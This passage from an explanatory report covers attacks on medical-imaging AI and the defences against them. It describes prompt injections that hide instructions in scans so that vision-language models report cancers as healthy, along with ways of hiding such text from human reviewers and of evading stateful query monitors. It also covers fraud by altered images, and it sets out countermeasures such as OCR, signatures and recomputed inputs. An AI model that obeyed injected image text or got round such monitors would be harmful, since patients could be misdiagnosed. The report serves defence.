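Instead of a phrase search, a language model could screen the log, but false alarms then become a problem. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) had two models sort 464 risky patient questions and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet missed 0.86% of the risky questions and flagged 16% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. The harmless questions were designed to resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary questions would probably cause fewer false alarms.

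When an attacker kept up the pressure over four turns, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 48.5%. Most of the errors put a message in the wrong category of risk. The model still missed only 1% to 7% of the risky messages, so an alarm that ignored the category would have kept working. However, a risky question is not necessarily a sign of tampering, because a worried patient might sincerely ask many of these questions.

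Text logs are more useful for explaining a wrong answer afterward than for detecting an attack as it happens. Once a patient has been harmed, someone can read the messages that led to the answer and may see how they misled the model. Looking at a perturbed scan would not show this.

### Text written inside an image

An attacker can also write an instruction into the picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and told them to describe the organ but report that it looked healthy. The table shows how often the models missed the cancer. The last column combines instructions typed into the prompt with instructions written in an image.

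| Model | Missed without the instruction (%) | Missed with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Some of the instructions were written in tiny letters or in dark grey on near-black, so people could easily overlook them. Clusmann and colleagues also tried asking the model to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither defence worked for three of the four models, but asking for ethical behaviour reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

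*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of ten models on detecting tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. None had been validated for diagnosis, and they were unreliable even without an attack. The table gives the median percentage across the ten models.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tumour-free scans called tumours | Attack success |
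|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scan | 69 | 41 | – |
| Visible false report in the image | – | 100 | 97 |
| Hidden text | 43 | 84 | 57 |
| Hidden text, with defensive instructions to the model | 56 | 67 | 44 |

When the false report was visible, every model misclassified every tumour-free scan as showing a tumour. Hidden text, which human reviewers couldn't see, had less effect. Akbasli and colleagues conclude that hospitals need safeguards around the model, including software that checks images for text before the model receives them.

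Optical character recognition (OCR) finds shapes that look like letters and converts them into a string of characters. A log can store that string beside the image, where it can be searched like a prompt. Some hospitals and research groups already use OCR to remove patient names. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes work at Google in which software reads the text in DICOM images and handles it like text from the rest of the file.

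Attackers are limited in how well they can hide text, because the target model has to read it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that blending text into the background hides it from people but can also stop the model from following it. Clusmann and colleagues' results partly support this. Lowering the text's contrast reduced the share of cancers missed by Claude 3 Opus from 69% to 14% and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 58% to 33%, but made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Their dark grey letters were 17 grey levels brighter than the background, which is hard to see on a screen, but software can easily reveal them by stretching the contrast.

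OCR misses some text. In tests of OsiriXGPT, it found and masked the labels in 189 of 210 MRI slices (90%). *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that OCR-based defences made instructions hidden in document images less effective but still let some through. Lee, Mohta and colleagues report in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* that ordinary OCR programs copy imperfect text character by character, while vision-language models often correct or rewrite it. A log that stored the corrected version might lose the odd spelling an investigator was looking for.

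Medical images also contain plenty of legitimate text, such as dates on X-rays and measurements on ultrasound images. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, disguised false statements as device information in surgical videos. On ten clips that showed bleeding, this reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 80% to 50%, as much as an undisguised message did. The disguise made the attack less effective on the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output occasionally included a warning that the text in a video didn't match the footage, and a log could preserve such warnings.

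Masking all text would avoid the need to judge it, but *De-identification of medical imaging data* warns that this can remove useful information. For example, a radiologist needs the text marker that shows which side of the body is the left.

OCR can't help detect a perturbation that contains no letters. It would return an empty string, or only the scan's usual labels, as it would for an untouched image.

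### Searches leave a trail

A single altered image is hard to recognize as an attack, but a black-box search for one may stand out in the logs, because the attacker usually has to submit many slightly different versions of the same scan. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that stores earlier queries and looks for runs of very similar ones. This defence easily detected the leading attacks of the time.

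Video cameras and other harmless sources also produce runs of similar images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore added a second check, which looks at how the model's scores change during a run. An attacker uses each score to choose the next query, so successive scores tend to be related. For n scores, the check calculates

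$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here ρ_k is the correlation between each score and the score k queries earlier, and h is the largest gap considered. A large Q means the scores are unlikely to be independent. In a run of 15 scores where only neighbouring queries are compared (h = 1), a correlation of 0.7 gives Q = 8.9, while a correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7. At the significance level Lee and colleagues chose, the threshold in this example would be about 5, so the method would flag only the run with a correlation of 0.7.

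They hid attack queries among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of which were stills from video cameras. The table shows the average over five attacks, in percent. Blacklight is an older method based only on similarity. The tuned version uses settings that Lee and colleagues chose to maximise its accuracy.

| Photographs | Method | Attack queries caught | Flagged queries that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
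| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 97 | 31 |
| | Blacklight, tuned | 67 | 0 |
| | New method | 100 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 91 | 42 |
| | Blacklight, tuned | 54 | 0 |
| | New method | 100 | 6 |

The paper labels the last column a false-positive rate but defines it as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. If that definition is right, the new method's false-alarm rate in the usual sense, the share of all 7,000 harmless images that it flagged, was below 1% on average. The method needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Attacks that use only the model's final label can need tens of thousands of queries, so a hospital could stop them very early.

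Hospital scans would be a harder test than these photographs. Neighbouring CT slices look alike, so an ordinary scan sent slice by slice would probably trigger the similarity check. It could also fail the second check, which assumes that the scores of harmless images are independent. The model's score should rise and fall smoothly as the slices pass through a tumour, so neighbouring scores would be highly correlated even without an attack. The monitor would have to group slices by examination and look for repeated submissions of the same slice.

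Attackers can also adapt. The 2019 paper described a general strategy for evading its own defence, and researchers later found ways around Blacklight. Lee and colleagues report that their method withstood one established adaptive attack, but nobody has tested it on medical images. Monitoring each account separately fails if the attacker has several, so the system should compare queries across all accounts.

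### Fewer queries and less informative answers

A hospital can also slow the search by limiting how often each scan can be submitted, since a radiologist rarely needs to submit the same scan more than a few times. With a limit of 20 submissions per scan per day, a search of 10,000 queries would take 500 days. The system would have to recognise altered versions as the same scan, for example by accepting images only from the hospital archive and counting requests by examination.

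Withholding scores removes much of the information that guides an attacker. The attack on MedGemma and Qwen3-VL relied on token scores, and the paper's abstract recommends monitoring such exposed signals. Rounding scores also helps. If a small change to the image raises the probability of a wrong answer from 12.1% to 12.3%, a service that reports whole percentages shows 12% both times, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped. Lee and colleagues say a defender can easily stop attacks that rely on scores by truncating or adding noise to them.

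Attacks that need only the final label would still work, but their longer searches are easier to notice. Clinicians may also lose a confidence score they find useful. The hospital can still log the exact scores, which it needs for the second check that Lee and colleagues propose.

### When the attacker submits only one image

An attacker can prepare the perturbation elsewhere and submit only the finished image. If the hospital uses an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker can run the same model privately and make as many attempts as needed. Otherwise, the attacker can develop the perturbation on a public model and rely on it transferring to the hospital's model, as Ghosh and colleagues did with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hospital's log then contains one normal-looking scan, one ordinary question and one answer, with no series of similar images to reveal the attack. Limiting queries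 or hiding the model's scores would not have hindered it.

Transferring an attack from a substitute model is less reliable than searching on the target itself. Lee and colleagues note that the substitute needs training data close to the target's and can be expensive to train. Public medical models reduce both difficulties. An unsure attacker might test a few versions on the real system, but these could easily pass for a technician resending a scan.

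If a clinic alters many patients' images, an insurer could notice by counting the model's diagnoses, even without a detector for altered images. Suppose the model normally finds melanoma in 10% of the skin images that clinics submit. A clinic that submits 200 images should get about 20 positive results, with a standard deviation of about 4. If it altered 20 of the negative images so that the model called them positive, it would get about 40, which is very unlikely by chance. However, a clinic that specialises in skin cancer could also get 40 without altering any images. A single altered image would not change the count enough to notice.

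## Where images can be altered, and which integrity checks reveal it

A faint perturbation can get past the radiologist, the detector and whoever reads the logs, because these checks all rely on the image's appearance or its effects. A hospital with a trusted copy of the original scan can find the change more easily by comparing that copy with the one given to the model, then checking whether anyone authorised the difference. This works even if the change is small, smooth or confined to the background. It also avoids false alarms about scans from unfamiliar machines, since an unaltered scan still matches its own original.

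A file's provenance is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. This record is only as reliable as the earliest copy the hospital can trust, so it depends largely on where an attacker could have altered the file.

### Where someone could alter a scan

Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) lists nine places where imaging data is at risk as it moves, including the scanner, the archive and reporting software. The table below covers the points that matter most for a model's input.

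| Point | Who may have access | What a later check could use |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and reconstruction | Technologists, service engineers, the scanner's manufacturer | Raw measurements, if anyone kept them |
| Transfer to the archive | Network staff, intruders on the network | The scanner's own copy, until someone deletes it |
| Archive | Administrators, vendors, other systems on the same storage | A backup, or a signature made before the scan arrived |
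| Export to a disc or another hospital | Staff at both ends, the patient | The sending hospital's archive |
| Upload from outside | The patient or clinic that submits the image | Often nothing |
| Copy sent to the model | The AI vendor, the cloud operator, hospital IT staff | The archived scan |

Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, cite studies from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of medical image archives reachable from the internet. Until 2004, the DICOM standard had no way for a workstation to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image. Hospitals also often let several systems share storage servers, so one infected system with unlimited write access could damage the others' files. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* reports that 44% of the servers in its study of exposed DICOM systems fell into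 groups running identical software, so an attack that works on one may work on many. Reaching an archive is a first step toward replacing files in it, but doesn't necessarily give an attacker the ability to do so.

Checking images at every stage of the pipeline would be extremely costly and hard to put into practice, as Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018, because there are so many possible attackers at so many stages. A single comparison between the archived scan and the model's input is much cheaper and covers every step between those two points.

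### Demonstrations and real incidents

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a clinical case of an adversarial perturbation. The attacks described so far are all demonstrations. Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves. The CT-GAN team, which added and removed lung nodules, intercepted scans on a working hospital's network during an authorised penetration test. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* lists malicious image manipulation as a possible attack to prepare for.

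Cyberattacks on healthcare are common, and most reported ones involve stolen data or locked systems. According to FBI figures cited by Healthcare in Europe, US healthcare organisations suffered 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in 2025. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack to demand payment, but an attacker who alters a scan wants the change to go unnoticed.

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told the same outlet that there is no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Chen also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to support without that data.

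The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A successful attack could pass for an ordinary misdiagnosis, especially once the hospital has deleted the model's copy of the image. But there may also be few cases to find, because someone who wants to defraud an insurer can do so without any knowledge of neural networks, by billing for a procedure that never took place.

### What encryption protects

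A scanner and an archive can protect the studies sent between them with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects websites. The archive presents a certificate, a digital file that ties its identity to a cryptographic key, and a careful hospital requires one from the scanner too. The machines then agree on a temporary secret key, which they use to encrypt the data and to attach a code to each piece that lets the recipient detect any change made in transit. DICOM has included a TLS option since 2000. If an old scanner doesn't support it, the hospital can put a small gateway computer beside it to add the encryption.

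Encryption protects a scan only during transfer. Once the archive has decrypted the file, anyone with write access can change it, and a later encrypted transfer will deliver the altered version. DICOM's *Supplement 41* gives as the reason for adding digital signatures to the standard that secure transfer provides no integrity check over the lifetime of an image.

Some systems rely on a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short checksum that catches accidental transmission errors. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends against using CRCs as a security control because they don't protect against deliberate changes. An attacker who edits the file can compute a new CRC. The attacker can also replace a cryptographic hash stored beside the file, so a hash helps only if the hospital signs it or stores it where the attacker can't edit it.

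### How a digital signature works

A signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. To sign an image x, the scanner computes its hash H(x) and combines it with the private key to produce the signature s:

$$s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private}}\left(H(x)\right)$$

The scanner stores the signature s in the file's header, together with a certificate containing the public key. A recipient of the file x′ computes its hash H(x′) and uses the public key to check whether s is a valid signature for that hash. If someone has altered the image, the check fails, because an attacker can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the scanner's private key.

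The signature establishes different things depending on who signed and when. DICOM has one signature profile for the device that creates an image and another for the person who approves it. Under DICOM (2026), an approval signature can verify that the pixel data is the same as what the technician or physician saw. If someone altered the image before approval, the signature verifies the altered version. A technologist who can't see a perturbation would approve the altered image, so the scanner should sign first, as soon as it has reconstructed the image.

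LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, the documentation for a software toolkit, explains that the signer chooses which data elements a signature covers. A signature on the pixel data alone would not reveal changes to the header. The header holds the intercept used to calculate HU values, and raising it by 10 HU would brighten most of the tissue in a 400 HU window by about six grey levels without changing the stored pixels.

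DICOM still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash functions for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. An attacker who prepared such a pair could have one file signed and later swap in the other. The standard also permits SHA-256, which has no known weakness of this kind.

An attacker can also delete the signature. If a hospital receives a mixture of signed and unsigned images, a missing signature looks normal. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* reports that Benoît Desjardins, a specialist in imaging security, proposed that receiving systems routinely check the creator's signature and be able to warn users if it is missing or can't be verified. These checks would work best with scanners known to sign everything.

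Signatures also have a limited lifespan, typically a few years according to Eichelberg and colleagues, because certificates expire and computers get better at breaking old algorithms. Re-signing a large archive that often isn't practical. Instead, the hospital can publish the hashes in a blockchain or send each one to a trusted timestamping service, which signs it together with the date.

A watermark hides a code in the pixels as fine noise that people can hardly see, which makes it harder to remove than a signature. But Eichelberg and colleagues note that watermarks degrade the image and have never been standardised, and that a network might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. Adding noise also seems a poor way to protect a model if a change of one grey level can mislead it.

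### Recomputing the model's input

A signature on the archived file can't directly verify what the model received, because windowing and resizing have changed every pixel by then. But those steps follow fixed rules, so a hospital can run them again on the archived scan and compare the results:

1. Just before the image enters the model, the AI server computes a hash of the input. It sends the hash to a separate log that it can't edit, along with the study's identifier, the slices used and the version of the preprocessing software.
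2. A different computer retrieves the archived study and checks the scanner's signature.
3. That computer runs the same version of the preprocessing software on the same slices.
4. It computes the hash of the result and compares it with the one in the log.

Suppose the model uses a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU. The software converts each stored value v to a grey level g, rounded to the nearest whole number:

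$$g = \text{round}\left(255 \times \frac{v + 160}{400}\right)$$

The table follows four neighbouring pixels. An attacker has changed each of them by one grey level on the way to the model.

| Stored value (HU) | Recomputed grey level | Grey level the model received | Difference | Recomputed by software that rounds down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 131 | 132 | +1 | 130 |
| 50 | 134 | 133 | −1 | 133 |
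| 52 | 135 | 136 | +1 | 135 |
| 57 | 138 | 137 | −1 | 138 |

No radiologist would notice these differences, but the recomputed values don't match, so the hashes don't either. The check detects a change of one grey level as well as it detects a large one.

The last column shows why the software version matters. If an update makes the software round down instead of to the nearest whole number, recomputing an unaltered image gives 130 and 133 where the model received 131 and 134. About half the pixels in a slice would be off by one, and every old scan would look tampered with. Ignoring differences of one grey level would prevent these false alarms, but it would also miss attacks as small as those that defeated Ma and colleagues' classifiers. The hospital therefore has to keep every old version of the software and check each scan with the version that processed it.

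The preprocessing must also be deterministic, meaning the same file always gives the same result. Some of the defences described earlier use random shifts or added noise, which break this unless the log records the random numbers. Resizing can differ slightly between software libraries, and some calculations on graphics processors vary from run to run, so it is safest to compute the hash after the software has rounded the image to whole grey levels.

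Storing a 32-byte hash of each slice instead of the image would greatly reduce the storage needed. For 200,000 scans a year of 85 slices each, MedGemma's inputs would take up about 40 terabytes and the hashes about half a gigabyte. Comparing hashes shows which slice changed but not how, so an investigator studying the perturbation still needs the altered image. The server could keep its inputs for a few weeks and delete those that pass the check.

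False alarms should be rare because each scan serves as its own reference. Any that do occur should have an identifiable cause, such as an unrecorded update. However, nobody seems to have published a hospital trial of this check, so the false alarm rate in practice is unclear.

The check works only if the AI server reports the hash of the image the model actually receives. An attacker who controls the server could log the hash of the clean image and give the model the altered one. But that attacker could also change the model's answer directly and wouldn't need a perturbation.

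### Authorised changes and missing originals

Hospitals change image files for good reasons, and most of those changes break a signature. Lossy compression breaks any signature on the pixels. Lossless compression changes the hash of the whole file but not the hash of the decoded pixel values. An older Diagnostic Imaging article, *Security and DICOM*, notes that vendors disagree about which changes to a stored image are acceptable and that the standard set no clear rules.

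One solution is for the archive to check the old signature, make the change, sign the new file and record which file it came from. If the archive keeps the original, anyone can repeat the change later and compare the results. If it deletes the original to save space, they have to trust the archive.

Removing a patient's name alters less of the image if the software rewrites only the compressed blocks that contain the text. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a method that does this for JPEG images and leaves the other blocks exactly as they were. The hospital could then still compare those blocks with the original.

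An alteration during acquisition is the hardest to catch, because the scanner may digitally sign the altered image. The only earlier record is the raw measurements. Software could reconstruct the slice from them, as Schuppert and colleagues did for their noise study, but raw data takes up a lot of space and hospitals rarely keep it for long.

Images from outside the hospital may have no trusted original. A patient may bring a disc from another hospital or send a phone photograph of a mole. For the disc, the receiving hospital could ask the sender for a signed hash, but both hospitals would need a common system. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that US healthcare had no universally shared way to authenticate messages or verify their integrity. The photograph usually has no signature, and the patient's phone may hold the only other copy.

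Signatures are weakest against the kind of fraud that first drew attention to the problem. If a dermatologist alters images to justify unnecessary surgery, the clinic controls both the camera and the signing key, so the insurer receives a valid signature. That signature proves only that the clinic sent the image. This may still help later, since the clinic can't easily deny having sent it. A camera that signed each picture with a key the clinic couldn't extract would give better protection.

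### How widely hospitals use signatures

DICOM has offered signatures since 2001, but few hospitals seem to use them. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that very few scanners could encrypt transfers or sign images. They said hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their other devices can't use them, and manufacturers don't offer them because hospitals don't ask. Desjardins told Diagnostic Imaging that most of the standard's security features are unusable because manufacturers haven't implemented them.

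Managing the keys is another obstacle. Every scanner, archive and workstation needs its own certificate and a list of others to trust, and the certificates need regular replacement. In 2020, no widely accepted standard existed for automating this in an imaging network. A gateway can sign images for an old scanner, but the archive and the viewing software must still be able to check the signatures.

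This evidence is several years old and consists of expert descriptions rather than counts. Manufacturers may have improved since then, but there doesn't seem to be a newer survey. Recomputing a model's input is less affected by the problem because the hospital and the AI vendor can set it up without replacing any scanners. Without a scanner's signature, though, this check can show only that the model's copy matches the archive, not that the archived image is unaltered.

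### US rules and guidance

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, issued in February 2026, recommends that devices verify the authenticity of outside information, including input data, both in storage and in transit. The FDA distinguishes authenticity from integrity because an intact file may still come from an untrustworthy source. An AI product that accepted any scan sent over the network would not meet this recommendation.

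The guidance is not binding, but the law requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" (broadly, those with software that can connect to the internet) to provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. Its authentication recommendations concern who sent the data and whether anyone changed it. They don't call for tests with changes that resemble artifacts.

A separate FDA document on AI-enabled devices addresses the problem more directly. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the cybersecurity section lists AI threats that manufacturers should address, including model evasion, another term for adversarial inputs. The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe their preprocessing and any quality checks on input data, information a hospital would need to recompute the model's input. It recommends that manufacturers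 explain how their data represents the equipment and reconstruction settings the product will encounter. Representative data should expose a model to ordinary artifacts, but not to the worst combination an attacker could find.

The FDA published this document as a draft in January 2025 and had still not finalized it on October 22, 2026, according to the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber. The agency had put the final version on its B-list for the 2026 fiscal year, which FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* reserves for documents it will publish "as resources permit". The draft may already have some influence. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, even those that don't connect to the internet.

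The rules for vision-language models are less settled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper on whether the agency's existing approach is sufficient for generative AI. The discussion paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

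The American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM published new professional cybersecurity guidelines, which are not legally binding, in August 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, they cover protecting patient identities, controlling access, securing devices and restoring operations after an attack. When presenting the guidelines in 2026, co-author and neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warned that AI systems can affect image reconstruction and add or remove artifacts. He also said that hospitals should never load discs or USB drives into their systems without a rigorous review. That advice is aimed at malware, but the review would also be a natural point to check a digital signature.

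### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs. Their security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause mistakes, which the article calls adversarial examples. Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk* explains that most AI products for diagnostic imaging count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them under EU device law.

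Article 15 doesn't prescribe any particular test. A manufacturer could try a standard pixel attack, add a defence that works against it and never test a harmful combination of windowing and compression. The article does require the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which could lead to better tests.

These requirements don't apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the date, partly because the technical standards were late. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and manufacturers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those that public hospitals use, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.
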